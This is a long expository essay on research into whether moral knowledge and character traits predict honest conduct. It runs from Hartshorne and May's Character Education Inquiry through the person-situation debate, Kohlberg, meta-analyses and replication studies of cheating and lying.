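Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley made this point about the Inquiry in 1983. They noted that when Hartshorne and May combined tests into batteries, the batteries often correlated at .50 to .60 with one another or with teachers' ratings. For example, the combined tests of cheating by copying correlated at .52 with a battery of tests for other kinds of classroom cheating. In 1985, Epstein and O'Brien reexamined the Inquiry and other early studies that psychologists had cited as proof that behavior is specific to situations. When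 they combined measurements, they also found that the data supported broad traits.

Hartshorne and May already knew that long batteries are better than single tests. They reported a reliability of .89 for their five tests of persistence, but thought they would need twenty-four more to cover the trait reasonably well. In *Vindicating virtue* (2014), the philosopher Adam Croom gives the average correlation between the Inquiry's conduct tests as about .20. By the Spearman-Brown formula, five tests that correlate at .20 would correlate at only about .56 with five different tests of the same trait. The .89 therefore probably describes how closely the children's rankings would match if they took the same five tests again. Those five tests could still be a poor sample of the situations that call for persistence.

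The formula can also produce a high reliability from almost any positive correlation if enough tests are combined. A hundred tests that correlate at only .05 have a combined reliability of .84. A high reliability shows that the tests have something in common, but this common factor may have very little influence on any single act. The total also depends on which situations were tested. About three-quarters of the Inquiry's chances to cheat were in the classroom, so a total over all of them mainly measures honesty at school.

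Some supporters of character education have claimed more than the reanalysis shows. Fairchild quotes Edward Wynne and Kevin Ryan, who cited Rushton's work as evidence of higher correlations between teaching virtues and later virtuous acts. But aggregation shows only how consistent conduct is, not what causes it. Students in a class could stay in exactly the same order from most to least honest even if no lesson had affected their honesty.

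### The person-situation debate

The dispute over aggregation was part of a larger one about whether the person or the situation matters more. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed research on many traits and argued that the evidence for broad consistency was generally poor. He later traced the problem back to Hartshorne and May. Researchers since then had assumed that people's rankings on a trait should stay the same from one situation to the next, and he thought this was the wrong place to look for consistency. The larger dispute occupied many personality psychologists for over twenty years, according to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter.

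Mischel and others replied that aggregation does not help predict one act from another. The table above supports their point. However many tests go into the total, the correlation between two single acts remains .23. Even an unlimited record of a child's past conduct would correlate only .48 with the next act. A boy's record gives a teacher some help in predicting whether he will cheat on a particular spelling test, but much less than a reliability of .87 might suggest.

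Mischel also objected that averaging discards information. The two boys described earlier cheat only where they expect to be embarrassed, one at sports and the other at arithmetic. Their totals across both subjects are the same, so an aggregate score would make them look equally honest and hide the pattern that makes each of them predictable. Mischel came to think that such patterns, in which a person's behavior varies reliably with the type of situation, are a large part of personality.

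This is a good objection to treating the total as a complete description of a child, but it doesn't show that the total is meaningless. A school might reasonably want to know which pupils cheat most over a year, and a pattern that differs for every child is hard to find without many observations.

By the 1980s many psychologists had abandoned the view that traits hardly exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). William Fleeson argued in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that each side was right about something different. Traits are poor predictors of what a person does at a given moment, and a typical person's behavior varies a great deal. But traits predict very well how a person usually acts over long periods. The two right-hand columns of the table imply the same for the Inquiry's data.

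### The philosophers' argument about virtue

While psychologists were settling their differences, philosophers began to use the older results against virtue ethics. This theory, which goes back to Aristotle, holds that being good is largely a matter of having virtues such as honesty and courage. For Aristotle, a virtue is firm and hard to change, and a person who has it acts well even when doing so is difficult. Starting in the late 1990s, Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that few people have such virtues. Harman even wrote that "there is no empirical basis for the existence of character traits," though he later qualified his view.

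Their argument, adapted from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia, runs as follows:

1. If most people had virtues or vices in the traditional sense, careful experiments would show most people acting on them across a wide variety of situations.
2. Careful experiments do not show this.
3. Therefore most people do not have virtues or vices in the traditional sense.
4. Virtue ethics in Aristotle's style assumes that most people do have them.
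5. Therefore this kind of virtue ethics is in serious trouble.

In the opening premise, a virtue is a disposition to behave in certain ways. Some Aristotelians think a virtue is mainly a way of seeing, so that an honest person reliably notices what honesty requires. On this view, the experiments might show only that acting on what one sees is hard. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, replies that this makes virtue rather disappointing. He imagines the epitaph "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely." Most people would want more than that from an honest person, and the Inquiry distinguished moral knowledge from conduct for the same reason.

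The claim that experiments fail to show consistency rests on several kinds of evidence. Croom quotes the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who used the Inquiry to argue that a person who does not steal may still cheat, so labels such as "honest" do not fit. Harman and Doris relied more on experiments about helping. In one, people leaving a phone booth saw a stranger drop a folder of papers. Of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin return, 14 helped, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not. Later attempts to repeat this experiment ran into problems. In another experiment, 70 percent of people who were alone went to help a woman who seemed to have been hurt in the next room, compared with 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise.

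These results are more dramatic than a correlation of .23, but they bear less directly on consistency. Each person in the phone booth study had one opportunity to help, so nobody knows whether the same people would have helped somewhere else. If the study holds up, it shows that a trivial circumstance can change how a whole group behaves. Hartshorne and May tested the same children repeatedly, which is necessary to find out whether individuals are consistent. Their tests are therefore some of the better evidence for the premise.

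Even so, we cannot tell from a low correlation how many children behaved the same way twice. In the imaginary group of 100 children described earlier, 68 behaved the same way on both tests although the correlation was only .24. Doris can reply that 58 would have done so by chance. He thinks that calling someone honest should let us predict honest acts markedly better than chance. In this group, a child who was honest on one test had a 77 percent chance of being honest on the other, compared with 70 percent for a child picked at random.

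Gopal Sreenivasan raised a different question in 2002, asking whether the children saw the acts in the tests as dishonest. A boy who thinks that a dime left in a puzzle box belongs to whoever finds it can keep the dime and refuse to copy a classmate's answers without being inconsistent by his own standards, even though the experimenters classified both situations as tests of honesty. Rachana Kamtekar similarly argued in 2004 that an Aristotelian should look for consistency with a person's own values and goals, which may look like inconsistency to an outsider.

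This objection probably explains some of the low correlations. It is more convincing for the dime than for the vocabulary test, because few children can have thought they were supposed to write in the right answers while marking their own papers. It also fits poorly with the Inquiry's other main result. If children behaved consistently by their own standards, their statements about right and wrong should predict their conduct, but the correlation between the Duties test and the misuse of answer sheets was only −.25. This does not settle the question against Sreenivasan, because the Duties test did not cover the exact acts the investigators later tempted each child to commit. Investigators could test the objection better by asking children beforehand whether keeping the dime is stealing, and then looking only at those who said yes.

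Doris argues that most people lack the virtues, though he accepts that a few may be thoroughly honest or thoroughly dishonest. Many defenders of virtue ethics agree with him but deny that their theory needs virtue to be common. Aristotle himself thought it was rare and wrote that "the many naturally obey fear, not shame." He would not have been surprised that May's Manhattan pupils behaved worse when supervision slackened. On this view, virtue ethics describes what people should become, so it is no objection that most people fall short. In his later work Doris put more weight on the practical worry that a theory built around traits most people lack may be of little use to them.

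Christian Miller accepts that most people do not have the virtue of honesty but denies that they have no character. He thinks that most people have what he calls mixed traits, which he returns to in *Honesty Revisited*. A mixed trait combines tendencies that lead to good behavior in some circumstances and bad behavior in others. For example, a pupil may want to avoid failing and also want to think of herself as an honest person. She cheats only when she is close to failing and the cheating is small enough to excuse. Because she has the same desires each time, her character is stable, but it is neither honest nor dishonest.

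Miller's account fits the Inquiry's numbers about as well as any. It allows for a modest correlation between tests, a more stable total over many tests, and patterns like that of the boy who cheats only when he would be embarrassed. But it could fit almost any numbers, because someone can propose a combination of desires to explain whatever a person does. To be useful, it has to predict who will cheat in a new situation.

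### Recent measurements of honesty

Newer studies have the advantage of measuring personality and dishonest conduct in the same people. In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025) tested 1,916 people on two tasks in which they could gain by being dishonest. Participants also completed personality questionnaires, including one for Honesty-Humility, one of the six broad dimensions of personality in the HEXACO model.

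People who scored lower on Honesty-Humility behaved more dishonestly. According to the University of Marburg's *New publication* (2024), several measures of agreeableness were also related to dishonesty, but adding them to Honesty-Humility did not improve the prediction, while adding Honesty-Humility to any of them did. Narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) were also related to dishonesty, almost entirely because of what these four traits have in common. A general trait therefore seems to be related to who cheats, which is hard to explain if people have only habits tied to particular situations.

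*How often do you cheat?* (2024) reports more mixed results. The researchers gave each participant several opportunities to be dishonest. Some were honest in every task and some dishonest in every one, but others changed from task to task. Honesty-Humility scores did not differ significantly between honest and dishonest participants, and the researchers suggest that some people may have given flattering answers to the questionnaire. Repeated tasks within one experiment are also more alike than a vocabulary test and a party game, so the participants who never varied are clearer evidence of what Doris calls stability than of consistency.

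This work supports the view that honesty is a real trait that varies between people, although each person's conduct also varies with the occasion. It gives less support for relying on statements of principle. In an honesty questionnaire, people mostly report how they behave or what they would be willing to do, whereas a test of moral knowledge measures whether they know what is right.

### What became of the finding about moral knowledge

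Hartshorne and May were right that one honest act is a poor guide to the next. But reanalyses of their data showed that a child's record over many situations is fairly stable, so they were too quick to conclude that no general tendency lies behind such acts.

Reanalysis left the finding that moral knowledge is a poor guide to conduct largely unchanged, partly because most of it addressed other questions. Aggregation does affect the finding somewhat, since Rushton and his colleagues noted that combined conduct scores also correlated more strongly with moral knowledge than single tests did. If moral knowledge correlated at .25 with each of nine tests of honesty, and the tests correlated with one another at .23, it would correlate at about .45 with their total. A correlation of that size would predict fairly well which children are more honest over a year.

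But part of any such correlation would come from intelligence. Hartshorne and May found little evidence that moral knowledge develops separately from mental age, so a child who does well on the Duties test may cheat less in class simply because she can do the arithmetic. Adding up other occasions also does not raise the original correlation of .25 when predicting what a child will do on one particular occasion.

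## Later research on whether moral judgment and attitudes predict action

Hartshorne and May's evidence that moral knowledge hardly predicts conduct came from children and tests that asked mostly about duties in general. Later researchers tested adults, asked about attitudes and reasons as well as knowledge, and eventually combined the results of many studies. On the whole, they found a small positive relation.

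### Corey's students

In 1937 the educational psychologist Stephen Corey compared what 67 college students thought about cheating on exams with whether they cheated. The students filled in an attitude questionnaire and took five true-false tests. Corey scored each set of papers privately, returned them unmarked and let the students grade themselves. He measured cheating by the difference between the score a student reported and the real one, much as in the Inquiry's duplicating technique.

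Corey found a correlation of .02 between attitude and cheating. Because he combined five tests, chance variation in a single test cannot easily explain the result. But with only 67 students, the true correlation could lie between about −.22 and .26 by the usual margin of error. The result is therefore compatible with no relation and, just barely, with one as strong as the Inquiry found.

Corey found that whether students cheated depended far more on their preparation than on their opinions about cheating. Those who did badly on a test were more likely to falsely raise their scores. Such differences in ability and motive weaken any relation between attitude and conduct.

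In contrast, *Classroom Cheating* (1971) reported that attitudes and behavior were largely consistent among 193 undergraduates who had three opportunities to cheat while scoring tests. However, the students seem to have given their opinions after they had the chance to cheat, so some cheaters may have changed their opinions to excuse what they had done.

### Matching the question to the act

In 1977 the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein proposed an explanation for why attitudes predict behavior well in some studies and not at all in others. Their principle of correspondence holds that an attitude predicts behavior to the extent that the measures of the two match on four elements: what the person does, what they do it to, where they do it, and when. A general attitude should therefore predict the sum of many different acts, and an attitude toward one specific act should predict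 that act.

Take four imaginary students who rate, from 0 to 10, how wrong it is to cheat in general and how wrong it is to raise their own mark on a weekly quiz. Each then has four chances to cheat:

| Student | Cheating in general | Raising a quiz mark | Quiz | Homework | Exam notes | Essay | Times cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 2 | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Sam | 7 | 9 | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
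| Tessa | 5 | 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Will | 3 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

Ruth disapproves of cheating more than anyone else, but she thinks the quizzes are too trivial to matter. The general rating has a correlation of zero with cheating on the quiz and −1 with the total number of times a student cheated. The specific rating has a correlation of −.91 with cheating on the quiz and zero with the total. A researcher who had asked only the general question and observed only the quiz would have concluded that attitudes have nothing to do with cheating.

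Attitudes can predict an action better when the questions are about that specific action. In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women several questions about contraception and checked two years later whether they had used birth control pills. Attitude toward birth control in general correlated at only .08 with using the pill. Attitude toward using the pill correlated at .53, and attitude toward using it during the next two years at .57.

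The principle only partly explains Corey's result, because he had already asked about examinations rather than honesty in general. It is also less useful for studying moral knowledge, because an attitude is a person's overall view of an act, which can include how much they want to do it. A student may say that raising a quiz mark is wrong and still favor doing it on Friday. More specific questions tend to predict better partly because the answers reflect less of what the person thinks is right and more of what they intend to do.

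### Kohlberg's change of question

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that earlier researchers had asked children for the wrong thing. Nearly every child knows that cheating is wrong, so he studied the reasons they gave. From the late 1950s he presented children with dilemmas. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that he cannot afford and that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored the children's reasoning rather than whether they thought Heinz should steal. He placed a boy who says that Heinz should not steal because he would go to jail at a different stage of moral reasoning from a boy who says that he should not because society depends on laws.

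Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral reasoning, grouped in pairs as preconventional, conventional and principled. The theory suggests why a person's reasons might predict conduct when moral knowledge does not. If a girl's only reason not to copy is that the teacher will punish her, she loses that reason when the teacher leaves the room. But if her reason is that the other pupils trust her not to, it still applies and could keep her from copying.

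Fraenkel (1980), in *The Relationship between Moral Thought and Moral Action*, collected several tests of this idea. In one of them, Richard Krebs and Kohlberg interviewed 100 sixth graders and gave them opportunities to cheat:

| Stage | Typical reason for doing right | Resisted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 19% |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | 36% |
| 3 | Approval from other people | 22% |
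| 4 | Law and established rules | 45% |
| 5 | The agreements and rights behind the rules | 80% |

The lowest and highest stages differ greatly, but the stages in between are out of order, since children at stage 2 resisted more often than those at stage 3. In a study of college students, 11 percent of those at the principled level cheated on an examination, compared with 42 percent at the conventional level. But only nine students were at the principled level, so the 11 percent was one person, and two more cheaters would have raised it to 33 percent.

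Fraenkel also describes interviews with more than 200 Berkeley students during the protests of the 1960s, when they had to decide whether to join a sit-in for freedom of political communication. Of the students at stage 6, 80 percent joined, compared with about 10 percent of those at stages 3 and 4. But 80 percent of those at stage 2 also joined, presumably for other reasons. This is a difficulty for both the theory and the study, because a stage describes how people argue, and people who argue in very different ways can reach the same decision.

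Pupils may also learn to produce high-level reasoning on paper. *Cognitive morality and cheating behavior in religious and secular school children* compares 68 sixth graders from secular public schools with 57 from religious ones. It reports that the religious pupils reasoned at a higher level and resisted temptation more on a pencil-and-paper test, but resisted it less when they had a real chance to cheat. A written test of temptation can therefore rank two groups in the opposite order from a real one, though the comparison does not show that religious teaching led to cheating, because the schools may have differed in other ways.

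### Blasi's review and the meta-analyses

The psychologist Augusto Blasi took Kohlberg's theory seriously but doubted that reasoning was enough to produce moral action. In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), he reviewed more than 70 studies of delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life behavior. Roughly three-quarters of them found that people with more mature moral reasoning behaved better. The support was weaker for honesty than for delinquency, where it was clearest because young offenders usually reasoned at lower stages than other young people.

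Blasi's count makes it hard to believe that moral reasoning and conduct are unrelated, but it does not measure how closely they are related. A statistically significant relation can be tiny, and a study with too few participants can miss a real one. If the true correlation is .20, about half of studies with 100 participants will miss it. Three-quarters of the studies Blasi counted found a relation, which suggests that the correlation was stronger, that many samples were larger, or that some researchers never published null results.

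In the meta-analysis *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015) started from Blasi's collection and added research published up to 2013, for a total of 151 studies spanning 71 years. The average correlation between moral development and action was a little above .20 for altruism, real-life behavior and resistance to conformity. It was lower for honesty, the type of conduct that Hartshorne and May studied most. The correlation did not vary with the participants' age or sex or the method of the study.

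Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo call the effect medium rather than low and conclude that promoting moral reasoning is a sound way to improve behavior. Their data don't establish the second claim. A correlation of .20 could arise because better reasoning makes people behave better, or because intelligence or a stable home helps with both. To find out whether lessons in moral reasoning improve conduct, researchers would have to give the lessons to some students and not to others, then compare how the two groups behave.

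Other researchers measured how much people care about being moral, which they called "moral identity." The standard questionnaire lists nine qualities, including fairness, honesty and kindness, and people rate statements such as "I strongly desire to have these characteristics." Many psychologists expected moral identity to predict behavior better than moral judgment does, because someone who knows the rules may not care about them.

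When measured by questionnaire, moral identity predicted conduct only about as well as moral judgment did. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behavior. The correlation was similar for helping others, avoiding harm and following professional standards. The emotions that children expect to feel after doing right or wrong predicted conduct about as well, with a correlation of .18 in an earlier meta-analysis.

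The correlation was .25 when people reported their own past behavior but .17 when researchers observed their behavior. Part of the difference may arise because people who like to look good can exaggerate both their ideals and their record. But the correlation was also .25 for reports from other people, which are less prone to this exaggeration. Hertz and Krettenauer suggest that both kinds of report cover many situations over a long period, while an observation usually covers one. The principle of correspondence predicts that a general measure of identity will correlate more strongly with behavior across many situations than with behavior in one.

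They also looked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. Unpublished studies reported correlations about as large as published ones, which is evidence against such bias. But smaller studies tended to report slightly stronger effects, a mild sign of bias, because small studies with weak results are the easiest to abandon.

Hertz and Krettenauer calculated that it would take 5,066 missing studies with an average effect of zero to make the overall correlation of .22 statistically insignificant. This calculation concerns only whether the correlation is above zero, but if every study counts equally, about 50 such studies would lower it to .15. The results also varied among studies by much more than chance would produce, so .22 is an average over quite different situations.

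### From judgment to act

These small correlations led psychologists to ask what else has to happen before people act on a moral judgment. Trevino (1992) points out that Kohlberg's theory is mainly about judging what is right, which is only one part of the process. The psychologist James Rest had divided the process into four parts: noticing that a situation raises a moral question, judging what is right, putting that judgment ahead of other goals, and carrying it out.

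A student grading her own quiz may fail at any of these points. She may think of changing an answer as tidying up and not notice that it raises a moral question. Sreenivasan's objection about the dime in the puzzle box is about this kind of failure. If she does notice, she may agree that changing the answer is wrong but care more about her grade. Or she may decide to be honest but give in when she sees how badly she has done.

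In 1983, Blasi set out a model of moral action that added another step between judging that something is right and doing it. He thought people usually decide whether they themselves are responsible for acting. They are more likely to accept the responsibility if being moral is central to how they see themselves, because failing to act would then be a kind of self-betrayal. On this account, two students can agree that someone should report a cheating ring, but only one of them feels that it is up to her.

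Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments give some support to the idea that responsibility matters. An experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Fraenkel reports that 26 of 40 continued to the highest level. When participants only had to operate a master switch while somebody else delivered the shock, 37 of 40 continued to the highest level, and they said afterward that the person delivering the shock had the real responsibility.

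Almost all the obedient participants in the original experiment later said they had done wrong. Solomon Asch found something similar when he had groups of confederates give obviously false answers about the lengths of lines. Participants who had gone along with the group agreed afterward that honest reporting was right. They had the principle and apparently understood it, but we do not know how clearly they had it in mind when they acted, because the experimenters asked them later.

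Moral knowledge may be only weakly related to conduct, even if knowledge is necessary, because several steps separate the two. Suppose a student who knows cheating is wrong must notice that the rule applies, accept that it is up to her to follow it, care enough to do so, and carry out her decision. If she has an 80 percent chance of completing each step once she reaches it, she will complete all four only about 41 percent of the time. A classmate who has never thought about the rule may stay honest because he is well prepared or because the teacher is watching. A researcher who compared the two would see little difference, although the rule influenced the first student's conduct.

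Such models easily explain a failure after the fact, because one of the steps must have gone wrong. They are useful only if researchers can measure a step in advance and show that it improves prediction, and moral identity has done this less well than hoped. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* makes the broader objection that the influences on moral action are so intertwined that deliberation rarely operates alone. For cheating in particular, Stephens (2018), in *Bridging the Divide*, seeks to explain the gap between judgment and action through motivation and self-regulation. Self-control is the most familiar explanation of that gap, and a study of young children tested it directly.

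### Children who know they will not share

Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave children aged 3 to 8 four scented stickers each at a museum in Boston. Some of the children could put as many as they liked in an envelope for another child who would come later. Others said how many they should share, and a third set of children predicted how many they would share if they had the chance. An equal split was two stickers:

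| Age | Said they should share | Predicted they would share | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

Children of every age said that they should share about equally, but only the oldest came close to doing so. The younger children also did not expect to follow the rule. This counts against the explanation that they intended to share equally but gave in to temptation when they saw the stickers, because children who overestimated their self-control would have predicted an equal split.

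Each column comes from different children, so the averages do not show that any particular child stated the rule, predicted that she would break it and then did. Smith and colleagues did compare judgment with conduct in individual children, by asking those who had made a real choice how many stickers another child should share. Among those aged 3 and 4, 70 percent had given fewer than they said the other child should give, compared with 58 percent at ages 5 and 6 and 24 percent at ages 7 and 8.

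The researchers also measured self-control with two games. In one, children had to say "day" when they saw a moon and "night" when they saw a sun. Children who did better at this shared slightly more, but the relation disappeared when the researchers controlled for age. In the other, children had to obey a toy bear and ignore a toy dragon. How well they ignored the dragon was unrelated to how much they shared, but the average score was about 11 out of 12, so the game could hardly have separated children with good self-control from the rest. The children's predictions are better evidence on this point than the games.

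Smith and colleagues think that children give more weight to the rule as they grow up. After sharing, 20 percent of the youngest children and 81 percent of the oldest mentioned fairness or kindness, among those whose explanations the researchers could classify. But the children gave these explanations after choosing, so their reasons would naturally fit what they had just done. A child who had given away half her stickers, for example, would say that it was fair. The children also chose in front of an experimenter, so the older ones may have cared more about looking fair.

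Even with these doubts, the averages show a large change in conduct with little change in moral knowledge. A test asking these children how many stickers they should share would have given nearly the same result at ages 4 and 8, but the number they gave away more than tripled between those ages.

### How strong the link is

Overall, general measures of moral judgment correlate about .20 with conduct in this research, and less with honesty. More reliable measures would raise the correlation somewhat. If the judgment test had a reliability of .8 and the conduct measure had a reliability of .5, correcting for attenuation would raise .20 to about .32. Asking about the particular act, or aggregating conduct over many acts, could raise the correlation further, but some of it would still be due to intelligence and upbringing.

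A relation of this size is easy to mistake for none. Imagine a school with 1,000 pupils, of whom 300 cheat on a test, and suppose that cheating has a correlation of −.20 with being in the upper half on moral knowledge:

| | Cheated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half on moral knowledge | 195 | 305 | 500 |
| Upper half on moral knowledge | 105 | 395 | 500 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

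Pupils in the lower half on knowledge scores cheat almost twice as often as those in the upper half, 39 percent compared with 21 percent. This difference would help a principal find where cheating was most common, but the scores would not help a teacher guess whether each pupil would cheat, because most pupils in both halves are honest. The teacher's best guess is still "honest" for everyone, which is right 700 times.

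It is reasonable to say that moral knowledge barely predicts conduct in this school. If it did not predict conduct at all, 150 pupils in each half would have cheated, and the meta-analyses are evidence against that. A small study like Corey's can easily miss such a weak link, since a researcher needs nearly 200 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .20.

Neither statement shows how much conduct depends on knowing the rule, since pupils who all know it might have cheated more if nobody had taught it to them. Correlations between people also cannot show whether a given person behaves differently when the rule is fresh in mind, so some researchers have had people recite a rule just before giving them a chance to break it.

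## Tests in which people state the rule and then act

People can use similar words about honesty for different purposes. A girl who tells a judge that lying is wrong shows that she knows the rule. A student who writes out the Ten Commandments before a test may remind himself of rules he already knew. A witness who says "I promise to tell the truth" commits herself to telling it. The girl's answer is the clearest case of recitation, which means correctly stating a principle without having to act on it. Researchers have studied all three uses by having people state or hear a rule and then watching whether they keep it.

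### Showing knowledge of the rule

Courts in Canada and the United States long tested children's understanding of lying before letting them testify. A judge asked the child what a lie is and whether lying is wrong, and heard her evidence only if she answered well enough and promised to tell the truth. *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors* (Talwar, Lee and colleagues, 2002) describes two American cases. In 1993 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., approved the testimony of a 3-year-old who kept insisting that she did not tell lies. Three years later the same court approved the exclusion of an 8-year-old who said she did not understand the difference between the truth and a lie. Excluding a child's testimony can lead to her abuser's acquittal.

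Judges also differed widely in what they asked. *A Legal and Psychological Critique of the Present Approach to the Assessment*, a survey of legal professionals in Ontario by the same researchers, found that judges often questioned children about their religious beliefs and asked them things too hard for their age.

Talwar and her colleagues tested whether good answers predict honesty. In their first experiment, 123 children aged 3 to 7 tried to guess toys from their sounds and could win a prize. For the last toy, a Barney doll, the experimenter played music from a greeting card, which gave no clue to what the toy was. She told the child not to peek and left the room for a minute while a hidden camera recorded. When she came back, she asked whether the child had peeked. Before or after the game, each child also heard a story about a girl called Katy, who eats a forbidden candy and tells her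 teacher that she didn't.

Most of the children knew the rule. About 81 percent said that Katy should own up, and 90 percent recognized her denial as a lie. 75 percent said they would confess if they broke a glass they were not supposed to touch. But 101 of the 123 children peeked at the toy, and 75 of those lied about it. After controlling for age, the researchers found no significant relation between the children's answers and whether they lied.

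Most of the children gave the same answers, which weakens this result as evidence. The researchers therefore looked separately at the 3-year-olds, whose answers varied more, and again found no relation, but that analysis included only 23 children. Even the main analysis, with 82 children, was too small to rule out a link as weak as the one in the meta-analyses.

In a second experiment, with 103 children, the answers did predict lying, but the children who lied were more likely than those who confessed to recognize Katy's denial as a lie. One explanation is that lying takes skill. Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* that children lie more as their self-control and their understanding of other people's minds develop. A child who understands that an adult can believe something false is better at lying and probably also at answering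 questions about lies. In the first experiment, only 9 of the 24 three-year-olds who peeked lied, compared with 66 of the 77 older children. The youngest children also had the most trouble with the questions, so a judge who excluded children for poor answers would tend to exclude those least likely to lie.

The questions were about candy and a broken glass, while the lie was about peeking at a toy. By the principle of correspondence, questions about peeking might have predicted the lie better. Talwar and her colleagues reply that judges seldom ask about the alleged crime either, so the courts have the same problem.

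A later experiment tested children's conduct and their judgment in the same game. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, had 96 Chinese children aged 4 and 5 hide a reward in one of two boxes and tell a partner where to look. A false answer won a reward for the child alone in one version and for both children in the other. Two months later, the same children watched puppets play the game and said whether the puppet had lied, whether that was good or bad, and what they would have said in the puppet's place.

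Whether children recognized and condemned the lie still did not predict whether they lied, with correlations between −.05 and .08. Their predictions about themselves were more closely related to lying, with a correlation of .37 when the lie helped both players and a nonsignificant .19 when it helped only the child. In the sticker study, too, children's predictions were closer to their conduct than their statements of the rule were. Kang and colleagues' prediction results need some caution, because they report average predictions of about 4 on a scale they describe as running from 0 to 1.

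Professors of ethics explain and defend moral principles for a living, so they have had more practice in thinking about them than young children have. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects, from universities in five American states. The professors rated how good or bad various acts are and then reported their own conduct. The topics included voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' e-mails. For some topics the researchers also had direct evidence of conduct, such as voting records.

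Ethicists had stricter views on some of these topics, but their conduct was not significantly better on any of them. For example, 60 percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of the other professors. The three groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at their last evening meal.

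*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), an earlier draft by Schwitzgebel and Rust, sets out what different theories of moral reflection predict. If reflection improves people, ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. If it mainly helps people justify what they were going to do anyway, ethicists' opinions should match their conduct unusually well. If it leads people to moral truths that they then ignore, ethicists should differ from their colleagues in their opinions but not in their conduct.

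The answers about meat fit the last theory best, but the other results are mixed. Ethicists' conduct matched their opinions more closely than other professors' did on voting, but less closely on charity. Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude in a later review, *The Behavior of Ethicists*, that ethicists are neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on their stated views.

The professors received three e-mails that looked like queries from students. Those who thought it worse to ignore students said that they replied more often, but their opinions had no significant correlation with whether they answered the three e-mails. From a survey alone, researchers would have had reason to think that the professors acted on their opinions. But a test of only three e-mails may be too unreliable to detect a weak relation.

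The comparison is also a limited test of what studying ethics does, because nobody assigned these professors to their subjects at random, and people who worry about their own conduct might be drawn to ethics. Only 58 percent of the professors replied. With about 200 people in each group, the survey could also have missed a difference of several percentage points. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that expert knowledge of moral principles makes a large difference to everyday conduct.

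### Being reminded of the rule

Knowledge might have little effect because people are not thinking about the rule when they act. If so, a reminder just before a temptation should help. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported an example of this in 2008. They asked 229 people to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then had four minutes to work on 20 grids of numbers, looking in each for two that add up to 10, such as 3.81 and 6.19. Two people, drawn at random, would win $10 for each grid they said they had solved.

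Half the participants tore out the page of grids and handed in only their reported score, so they could safely exaggerate. The other half handed in their work. To explain the results, Mazar and her colleagues proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder makes this harder. Researchers cited the article more than 1,600 times in ten years, and it contributed to policy recommendations for President Obama.

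Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, following a plan that the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 students at the 19 laboratories that met the conditions for it. The table gives the average number of grids solved:

| Recalled before the task | 2008, could cheat | 2008, could not | 2018, could cheat | 2018, could not |
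|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten books | 4.22 | 3.06 | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Ten Commandments | 2.77 | 3.12 | 3.55 | 3.20 |

In the original experiment, people who could cheat reported solving 1.45 fewer grids after recalling the Ten Commandments than after recalling books. In the replication, they reported solving an estimated 0.11 more, with a margin of error from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. No laboratory found a significant reduction, and the result did not depend on how religious the students were.

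However, the students cheated so little that even a perfect reminder could have lowered the average number of grids reported only slightly. Those who recalled books reported only about 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The students may have cared less about the money or worried more about getting caught than those at the elite university where the original experiment took place. Medical Xpress (2018) mentions another possibility, that participants now know more about research on dishonesty.

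The original researchers had measured cheating differently, by comparing the scores people reported when they could cheat with the verified scores of the other group. When Verschuere and his colleagues did the same with data from all 25 laboratories, the gap was 0.56 grids for students who had recalled books and 0.83 for those who had recalled the Commandments. Part of this gap may come from students who found the right numbers but forgot to circle them. But if the gap does reflect cheating, recalling the Commandments did not reduce it.

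The replication removes the best-known evidence that recalling a moral code makes people honest, but there was too little cheating in it to show that reminders never work. Verschuere and his colleagues recommend using tasks that detect cheating unambiguously and testing reminders other than religious ones.

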